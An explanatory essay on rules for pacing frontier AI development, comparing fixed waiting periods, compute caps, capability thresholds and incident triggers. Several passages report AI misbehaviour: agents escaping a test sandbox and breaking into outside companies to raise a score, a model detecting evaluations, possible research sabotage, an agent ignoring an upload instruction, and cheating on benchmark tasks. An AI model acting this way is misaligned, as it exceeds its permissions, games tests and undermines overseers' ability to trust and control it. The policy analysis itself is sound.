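# Fixed schedules and incident triggers in rules for pacing AI development

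## What a pacing rule for AI is made of

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping the work. A pacing rule is a law, or a policy that a company binds itself to, that does this. Some proposed rules use fixed dates and waiting periods. Others tighten when a test score crosses a threshold or after something has gone wrong. The idea entered mainstream politics only in 2026, and its vocabulary is still loose. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht complained that "no one knows what that means".

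A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December, so a rule about frontier models has to fix a reference point, usually a score on a set of tests or the amount of computing power used in training. The rule also has to cover models that are not public. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in a 2026 essay that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release.

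Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, separates weak from strong recursion in *Iron Makes Iron*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Recursion is weak when a technology is an important input into better versions of itself, as when railways carried the rails for new lines. It is strong when the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball says has never happened. Rules need this distinction because programmers at AI companies already use AI all day to build AI. A ban on "recursive self-improvement" that doesn't define the term could outlaw ordinary work or, read narrowly, nothing that anyone currently does.

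### How pacing became a live proposal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Within a year Google and Anthropic had both announced models that, by their own figures, beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

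Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so there was little to learn from them about how more dangerous systems would go wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on making models reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

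By the summer of 2026, AI companies had begun to say that they were close to automating their own research. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training and that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

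On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted the text with a tally from that evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about 4% of the three companies' combined staff as listed on LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

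The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that no mechanism exists for slowing down together. Their case rests entirely on automated research, and the text does not mention the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz attributes the long list of names to the narrowness of the request, since people could sign without believing it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was mealy-mouthed.

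In his September essay, Amodei moved from wanting the option to pace AI development to wanting it used. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because AI was helping to build it, and that the Hugging Face agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better behaved. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Altman said he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

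The claim about speed was the weaker of his two reasons, at least when he made it. Fist and Khan pointed out that an independent index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. Better support came in the autumn, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Skeptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing faster still. METR was confident that computing power for training did not explain the result. Ball answered that the computing power used to run models, which write the code and design the experiments, had grown enormously too. He reads the study as good evidence of weak recursion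 and almost none of strong recursion, because humans probably still specify the tasks. That seems right, though weak recursion at double speed may be reason enough to want a pacing rule. As Leicht argues, AI-assisted research could outrun institutions without any runaway loop.

### Pacing, pausing and ordinary safety rules

A pause stops AI development, while pacing lets it continue at a set speed. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the back. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a pause in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Leicht worries that a country would pause and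 then have to resume from a worse position.

A pause can be one setting of a pacing rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) listed four ways for the US government to pace AI companies. The simplest was a temporary pause until rules that would let training resume were ready.

Leicht stresses that pacing also differs from ordinary safety regulation. A government could slow the frontier without telling companies how to make their models safe, or require safety work without slowing development. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which works well as a test. Requiring companies to publish quarterly safety reports has little or no effect on that time. The same is true of requiring them to hold finished models longer before selling them, because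 capabilities inside the companies grow just as fast meanwhile, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* A cap on the computing power used for research does affect it. A safety standard affects it only if a company that fails the standard must stop developing.

### What a rule limits, and how strongly

Any pacing rule has to specify what starts it, what it limits, how strictly, and what ends it. Most published proposals concern the limit, and Leicht sorts possible limits into three types. Input limits restrict the resources used in AI development, above all computing power. They are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though he thinks they are also fairly easy to game. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before developing further. Speed limits cap how much progress developers can make at a time. Leicht would combine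 all three in sequence.

Lifland and colleagues propose limits that vary widely in strength. Their temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models for customers. A milder version would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, enforced by independent assessors. A company at that limit every month would pose a risk of about 11% over a year, so the number chosen matters at least as much as the kind of limit.

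Leicht's types overlap somewhat. ChinaTalk groups limits on using AI to automate research with limits on computing power, as restrictions on inputs and methods, while Amodei classes his version as a speed limit. Both are defensible, because the newest model is an input to research and withholding it slows the research down. The three types are best read as descriptions of what a rule limits, and one rule can limit two things.

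### What starts, changes or ends a rule

A rule can start or change in four ways, and it can end in the same four.

A pacing rule can take effect on a set date or after an interval fixed in advance, so nobody has to judge the state of AI to apply it.

A limit can take effect when a measurement crosses a set line, such as a score on a capability test or the share of a company's research that AI performs without human direction. A measurement can also raise or lower a limit already in force. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would use capability scores to adjust the shares of computing power after their rule takes effect. Fist and Khan want thresholds settled before any pacing begins, partly because thresholds may help people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate most research gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if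 it does.

An incident can also trigger a rule, meaning a defined harmful or unauthorized event, such as agents breaking into another company's computers. Unlike a test, which an evaluator chooses to run, an incident happens unprompted and may go unnoticed. The two can overlap, since a regulator that acts at the tenth incident is using the incident count as a measurement.

The remaining way is for a minister or agency head with the legal power to impose a limit to decide that conditions call for one. Leicht expects something like this by default if nobody prepares a better rule, with politicians calling in the chief executives and telling them that recursive self-improvement is now banned. The other three ways also involve people, because somebody has to certify the score or decide whether an event counts as an incident, but those people have less discretion.

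These definitions are harder to apply to actual rules. Suppose a law bars a company from using a new model to help build the next one until 60 days after training ends. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already observes a shorter one of its own. The end of training starts the wait, but it is not an incident, since nothing has gone wrong. No test result during the wait, alarming or reassuring, would change its length. But if the law covers only models that advance the frontier, a measurement would determine which models have to wait. And if Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal correctly, a qualified agency could extend the wait, so an official could decide when it ends.

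Suppose a company stops training after its agents break into another firm, and announces that it will restart on the first of next month. An incident started the pause, but a date will end it, whether or not anyone has found out how the agents escaped. If the company had instead promised to restart once outside evaluators confirmed a repair, the pause would have started the same way but could have lasted a week or a year.

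Anthropic's delay to its next model, which Amodei announced in November, is harder to classify because it has an end date that the company can extend on its own judgment. According to Freedom Bunker, no incident prompted the delay. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

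| Rule | What starts it | What it limits | How strongly | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | End of a training run | Use of the new model to build its successor | Complete bar | The clock |
| Pause after a break-in, with a restart date | An incident | Training | Complete stop | A date |
| Pause after a break-in, until evaluators confirm a repair | An incident | Training | Complete stop | A finding by evaluators |
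| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The company's decision | Start of one training run | Complete stop | January, or later if the company is not satisfied |
| Computing-power shares (Lifland and colleagues) | A government order | Computing power for capability research | About 5% left over, adjusted to capability scores | A better-prepared rule replaces it |

A label such as "calendar rule" or "incident rule" therefore describes only one part of a rule, and each part needs classifying separately. Criticisms of one part do not carry over to another. The complaint that incidents come too late is about how a rule starts, while the complaint that a date can arrive before anyone has fixed the problem is usually about how it ends.

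## Rules that run on the calendar

A calendar rule can set a fixed date, such as January 1, 2027, or an interval that restarts each time a company finishes training a model. The pacing proposals of 2026 include both kinds. The proposed intervals range from two weeks to nine months, and the total delay they would cause can't be calculated just by multiplying the wait by the number of models.

### The proposals of 2026

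Anthropic set the shortest interval, for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting models to do what their developents intend) is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

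Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but only for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase the law would have to define.

The longest interval, the nine-month lag on using a model for AI research, comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave slowing progress as one reason for the lag. They also worry that a capable model used for AI research could sabotage that research or train the next model to share its own aims. A lag delays the point at which any model in use could do either.

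*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, proposed a rule with a fixed start date. From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its compute (computing power) for capabilities research, which includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The paper's sample company uses 64%, so it would have to move more than three-quarters of that compute to serving customers, safety research and other uses. The 15% limit would stay fixed until someone replaced it, whereas the compute shares in the project's August proposal would change with a capability index.

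### What a wait does to a chain of models

Suppose each model helps build the next one and doubles the speed of the work. The first generation takes 120 days and the next three take 60, 30 and 15, for a total of 225 days. If the halving continues, the total never reaches 240 days, however many generations follow. Real companies could not do this, because training runs and chip deliveries take time, but this is the simplest form of the runaway loop.

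If a rule adds a 60-day wait before each generation, and capabilities research stops during each wait, the four generations take 465 days. The wait lengthens the first cycle by half, from 120 days to 180, and makes the fourth five times as long, from 15 days to 75. No cycle can fall below 60 days however good the models become, so a company could fit at most six generations into a year. A fixed wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when research is fastest, as its supporters want.

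Researchers would keep working during the newest model's 60-day wait, though, using the previous model. In this example the previous model is half as fast, so researchers do in 60 days what they could have done in 30 with the newest one, and the wait delays them by 30 days. By the fourth generation the delay is only 15 days, because they finish the work with the previous model before the wait ends. All four generations now take 330 days.

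| Wait before each generation | Four generations if capabilities research stops | Four generations if researchers use the newest permitted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 days | 225 days |
| 14 days | 281 days | 253 days |
| 60 days | 465 days | 330 days |
| 90 days | 585 days | 375 days |

The 60-day minimum between models also disappears. If the example continues, the sixth generation takes 15 days, because by then a model that has completed its 60-day wait can build its successor that quickly. The rule still slows development, since the sixth generation would take less than four days without any wait.

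How much time a wait loses depends on how much faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait loses between five and six days. A nine-month lag is harder to work around because the whole unregulated sequence in the example lasts only 225 days, so none of its four models could have been used in research before the sequence would otherwise have ended.

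### Estimates of the real delay

In a LessWrong forum post, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) replaced this sort of arithmetic with a detailed simulation. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which forecasts how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They give the same explanation as above, that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The table assumes halving only to keep the sums easy, so its extra 105 and 28 days are close to their figures by luck.

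Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published similar estimates a day earlier in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait kept up throughout, the delays are two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions. They come from the same group's modeling as the figures in Gould and Bostock's post, so the agreement between the two posts is weak evidence that either is right.

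Two of Lifland's assumptions are especially important: that the legal wait starts in January 2027, and that it applies to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls this generous. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. The real delay would then be close to zero.

The other assumption is about how good AI becomes at research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, another LessWrong post, reports that the AI Futures model takes compute growth as given, at about 180% a year, and has AI's "research taste" (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) improve rapidly. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will hold up in real use. In that variant, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives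 in February 2029 instead of June 2027. A wait would also be less urgent in the slower version, and it would probably gain less time because there would be less acceleration to hold back.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, will come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point at which nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, a total that appalled him. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. He demands that Anthropic stop, whatever its competitors do.

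Häggström's estimate of an 84-day delay explicitly assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock drop that assumption and get 37 days, so Häggström overestimated the delay in Anthropic's favor. These estimates do little to settle whether the company should stop on its own.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. In their results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, and about 2.1 when it is 60. Even if the ratio fell no further, a year's delay would need a wait of nearly six months. That makes the nine-month lag look less extreme than it did in August. Lifland also recommends a longer wait than Amodei's, though he likes the 14-day version as practice.

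Larsen and Dean estimate that their compute cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. Part of the reason is that companies would have less room for substitution than if they lost their newest model for 60 days, when they could use the previous one. Losing three-quarters of their research compute would affect them every day, whichever model they used. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

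The smallest estimate is for the measure that got the headlines, Anthropic's postponement of pretraining by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Pretraining is one of several inputs, and the company kept its other research going. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. He and Lifland disagree about how much one large run matters, and outsiders have little data to settle the question.

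The six weeks may have been more useful for the work done in them than for the delay itself. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, to make them harder to steal, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic could have done all of this without a delay, but probably more slowly, because the same people would have been busy with the new model.

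### Whether dates hold

No government has yet fixed a pacing date in law. The closest test of whether such dates hold is the European Union's AI Act, though it regulates how companies sell and use AI and does not try to slow frontier development. Its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. When the Act became law in 2024, those duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on August 2, 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

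Companies were supposed to meet the duties largely by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies ran late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the dates with a condition. Once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, the duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. Without that confirmation, they would start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products. Such backstop dates prevent a rule from being postponed forever if its condition is never met.

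The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the condition and kept the two backstops as fixed dates, mainly for legal certainty. Under the Commission's version, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice before its duties began, and the Commission would have decided when that notice started. In exchange for certainty, the legislators gave up any chance of an earlier start, since the dates they chose were the latest the Commission's text allowed.

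A later law postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those built into products. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied. The postponed duties depended on work that others had not finished. Other parts of the Act started on schedule, including the bans on practices such as social scoring in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. The general-purpose duties started three weeks after the Commission published a late code of practice explaining how to comply.

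A waiting period should be fairly safe from that problem, because it needs a definition of which models count and when training ends, but no long technical standards. A compute cap is much more exposed, because it needs a way to sort every job on a company's chips into capabilities research or everything else. Larsen and Dean published theirs on November 18, six weeks before the cap was meant to start, and they admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply.

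With a fixed date, an industry that wants a rule postponed also knows when to apply pressure, and near the deadline it can truthfully say that it is not ready. The European postponement still took a full legislative process of about eight months, which is some protection, but a company can move a date it set for itself much faster.

### What a fixed interval buys, and what it costs

A calendar rule works without anyone having to detect a danger, which matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes safety tests in which OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Good behavior in such tests is poor evidence of safety, so a rule that tightens only after a bad result may never tighten. A 60-day wait applies even to a model that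 passes every test, but it is useful only if evaluators can learn something in 60 days that they could not learn in one day. A model that hides its behavior from tests may keep hiding it for the full two months.

Under a fixed schedule, nobody has to make a new decision under commercial pressure. The wait is the same for every model, so a company can plan its research around it. This also makes the rule easier to follow, because staff can schedule safety work for the weeks when the new model is unavailable for anything else.

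Another claim by supporters, that calendar rules are easy to verify, is only half true. Counting 60 days is easy, but an inspector also has to know when training ended and what the company did with the model afterwards. The end of training is partly a matter of definition, because developers go on adjusting a model after its main training run. Tech Trenches compares the 14-day wait to the written rules its author gives coding agents. One of those agents twice uploaded code despite an instruction in capital letters not to. Anthropic also decides for itself where exempt safety work ends and capabilities work begins.

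Anthropic's October 26 filing, made before it sold shares to the public, provides a partial check on the pretraining delay. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining by "more than a month". A false statement there carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that the schedule did change. No such filing covers what a company's researchers do with a model during a two-week wait.

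Better checks are possible. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every company could monitor a waiting period, though Mowshowitz writes that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and on which model, sort the jobs, and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. The logs would also show whether a new model had been used for capabilities research during its wait. A wait would then be easier to verify than most safety requirements, because the auditor would only have to look for one forbidden use of one model, not judge whether the model was safe.

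The most serious weakness of fixed dates is that they don't adjust to new evidence, and evidence about AI has been changing quickly. Before November 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI could replace all human AI researchers before 2029. On November 10, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters thought this likely in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They warned that their hurried post might contain modeling errors. A legislator who relied on the earlier forecast to set a cap starting in January 2029 would have learned within months that, by the new forecast, it would probably come more than a year too late.

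An early start date can restrict companies before the risk justifies it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would start limits only when automated research passes a threshold for severe risk. They want any preparation to sacrifice little if the risk never materializes. A 15% cap from January 2027 would not meet that standard, because a company would lose most of its research compute whether or not AI was close to automating research.

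A waiting period does much better on the same test. The more new models contribute to research, the more withholding them for 60 days slows it, so the effect grows with the danger even though the number of days stays the same. A wait is therefore the better candidate for a rule adopted now, under uncertainty, and a cap makes more sense once there is good evidence that it is needed. However, the wait's effect is small, since 60 days appears to gain only about four months.

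A company that follows either rule can lose ground to rivals that ignore it. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The Straits Times reads the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of that pressure. Häggström considers the pressure an excuse, because he thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. A law would remove the problem among American companies, and if it set the same wait for all of them, none would need to trust the others' judgment about risk.

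The rule would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind the American frontier, based on public release dates, and adds about two months because American companies hold their best models back for longer. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a four-month delay would use up about half of that eight-to-nine-month lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

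Chinese companies would probably slow down too if American companies did, because they learn a great deal from American models, both by training on their outputs and by copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would significantly reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. On these figures, a 60-day wait looks acceptable. It is less clear whether the compute cap is, because that depends on an estimate of Chinese dependence that nobody has been able to test.

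Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable using some of it. None of them had a clear answer. A law with a waiting period has to state a number of days, so lawmakers would have to choose one.

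## Rules that tighten when a measurement crosses a line

Under an indicator trigger, a limit takes effect or becomes stricter when a measurement crosses a set line. Legislators who don't know how many days of delay are enough, or in which year they will be needed, can let the measurement determine both. Unlike an incident trigger, an indicator trigger can fire before anything goes wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a law with an incident trigger could have taken effect once somebody discovered the break-in. A law with an indicator trigger might have taken effect months earlier, when a test first showed that models could carry out such an attack. It might also never have taken effect, if nobody had run that test or if legislators had set the line too high.

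Regulators have the most experience with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can count it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify the count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which gives the developer extra duties but doesn't require a slower pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a much stricter international agreement, described by Ruiloba Portilla (2026) in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require developers to declare runs above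 10²².

A measure of training compute misses the improvement developers can now get by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Most of the 2026 pacing proposals therefore measure what models can do or how much they speed up research. The Institute for Progress wants thresholds for automated research. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

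### Adjusting compute shares to an index

The AI Futures Project's August proposal shows how a measurement could adjust a limit already in force. It sets minimum compute shares of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, and Lifland and colleagues would give outside auditors extensive access to each company to check them. For safety research, the auditors would check only that the company had published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether a project also makes models more capable, which is often impossible to tell. If a company used this compute to improve its models, publication would give its competitors the same improvement.

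Meanwhile the government would learn to measure frontier models, including unreleased ones, perhaps by having outside evaluators test them. It would combine the results into one figure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Lifland and colleagues want some benchmarks to be private so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Officials would then raise or lower the minimum shares according to the index.

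The government would have to adjust the shares often, because the compute in a fixed share grows with the company's total. At the compute growth of about 180% a year assumed in the AI Futures model, the 5% left over for capability research would equal 14% of the company's original compute a year later. The government would have to cut the leftover share to about 1.8% to hold research compute constant. Even then, models would still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. An index measures the improvement whatever its cause, which is the main reason to prefer it to a fixed share.

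The index would respond slowly, however. Suppose a model takes four months to train and test. If officials cut research compute in January, the effect first appears in the scores in May. An official who sees a high score in March may cut again before the January cut has affected the scores. Officials could also loosen the shares after a quarter of low scores that reflects a limit from the previous quarter. The government would do better to wait until each change has reached the index before adjusting the shares again.

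Lifland and colleagues admit that compute shares are an imperfect proxy for risk. They would prefer to cap risk directly, but they worry that risk assessment is subjective and therefore easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. An index score is cruder, but a court could check whether a company had exceeded it.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers accept the same "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a measure of capability and a first threshold, and no developer would go beyond it without showing that its safeguards were good enough. They would then work up to the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

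The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, the first threshold could hold for a long time, since each gain in capability would make the test harder to pass.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had proposed it eight days earlier. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. To calculate perplexity, evaluators give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. If the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that gave every correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four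 equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity has advantages as the measurement in a rule. A model can't earn a good score by breaking into the test environment, and developers already track perplexity throughout training and can forecast it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A limit on perplexity could therefore block a training run before it started, more reliably than a limit on test scores could.

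The figures OpenAI published with the proposal are harder to use. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives them as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models, with no unit. Perplexity as textbooks define it can't fall below 1, so these must be some related quantity, perhaps a logarithm or a ratio to a baseline. Any such score also depends on which text the evaluators use, how a model splits the text into tokens, and whether the model saw the text in training. Companies would have to agree on all of this before a limit of, say, 0.75 meant the same thing to each of them. They would also need to measure the score precisely, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08.

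A more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture much of what has improved AI recently. Pachocki concedes, according to Under30CEO, that reasoning techniques can raise a model's ability without changing its score. These techniques are important to OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the mid-2023 results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which learn, after their initial training, to work through problems in steps. If perplexity were the only limit, companies would put more effort into reasoning, and their models could become much more capable without getting any closer to the line. The limit would therefore depend heavily on the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions alongside perplexity, and those evaluations have the problems that perplexity avoids.

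Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Pachocki had not named a limit or a start date either. Leaving the number out makes the proposal easy to endorse, but a company about to cross a limit would have reason to argue for a higher one. It also delays the limits, and *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027 and that these could outpace progress in monitoring.

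### How early the line has to be

A limit triggered at the dangerous level takes effect too late, because capability keeps growing while somebody runs the test and believes the result, an official decides, and companies comply. If these steps take L months in total and capability doubles every D months, a model that crosses the line at capability T triggers a limit that takes hold when the frontier has reached T × 2^(L/D). To keep the frontier at or below the dangerous level X, the line has to satisfy T ≤ X × 2^(−L/D).

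If the lag is six months and frontier capability doubles every four months, capability doubles one and a half times during the lag, so the line has to be set at about 35% of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every three months, the line has to be set at 25%.

| Lag (L) | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 79% | 71% |
| 3 months | 59% | 50% | 35% |
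| 6 months | 35% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 6% | under 2% |

A government with a one-year lag would have to act on models with an eighth or less of the worrying capability, which most people would find hard to justify. Shortening the lag is usually better. If capability doubles every four months, cutting the lag from twelve months to three raises the threshold from 12.5% to 59% of the worrying capability.

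The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but recursive self-improvement would shorten it. Suppose a regulator sets the line at 35% using last year's doubling time of four months, and AI then doubles the speed of research, so that capability doubles every two months. The frontier would reach the dangerous level three months after crossing the line, which is three months before the limit takes hold. A cautious regulator would use the shortest doubling time it considers plausible.

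The formula also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. Many indices lack this property. If an index gains a steady 15 points a year, a six-month lag requires a margin of 7.5 points. A percentage score on a single benchmark may not allow a sensible calculation at all. On any scale, someone has to estimate X, the level at which models become dangerous, because nobody has measured it. Once someone has chosen X, the formula shows how large a margin the lag requires.

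### One model, several scores

An indicator trigger also depends on each model having a single score. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress, far more than the lag in most of the examples above.

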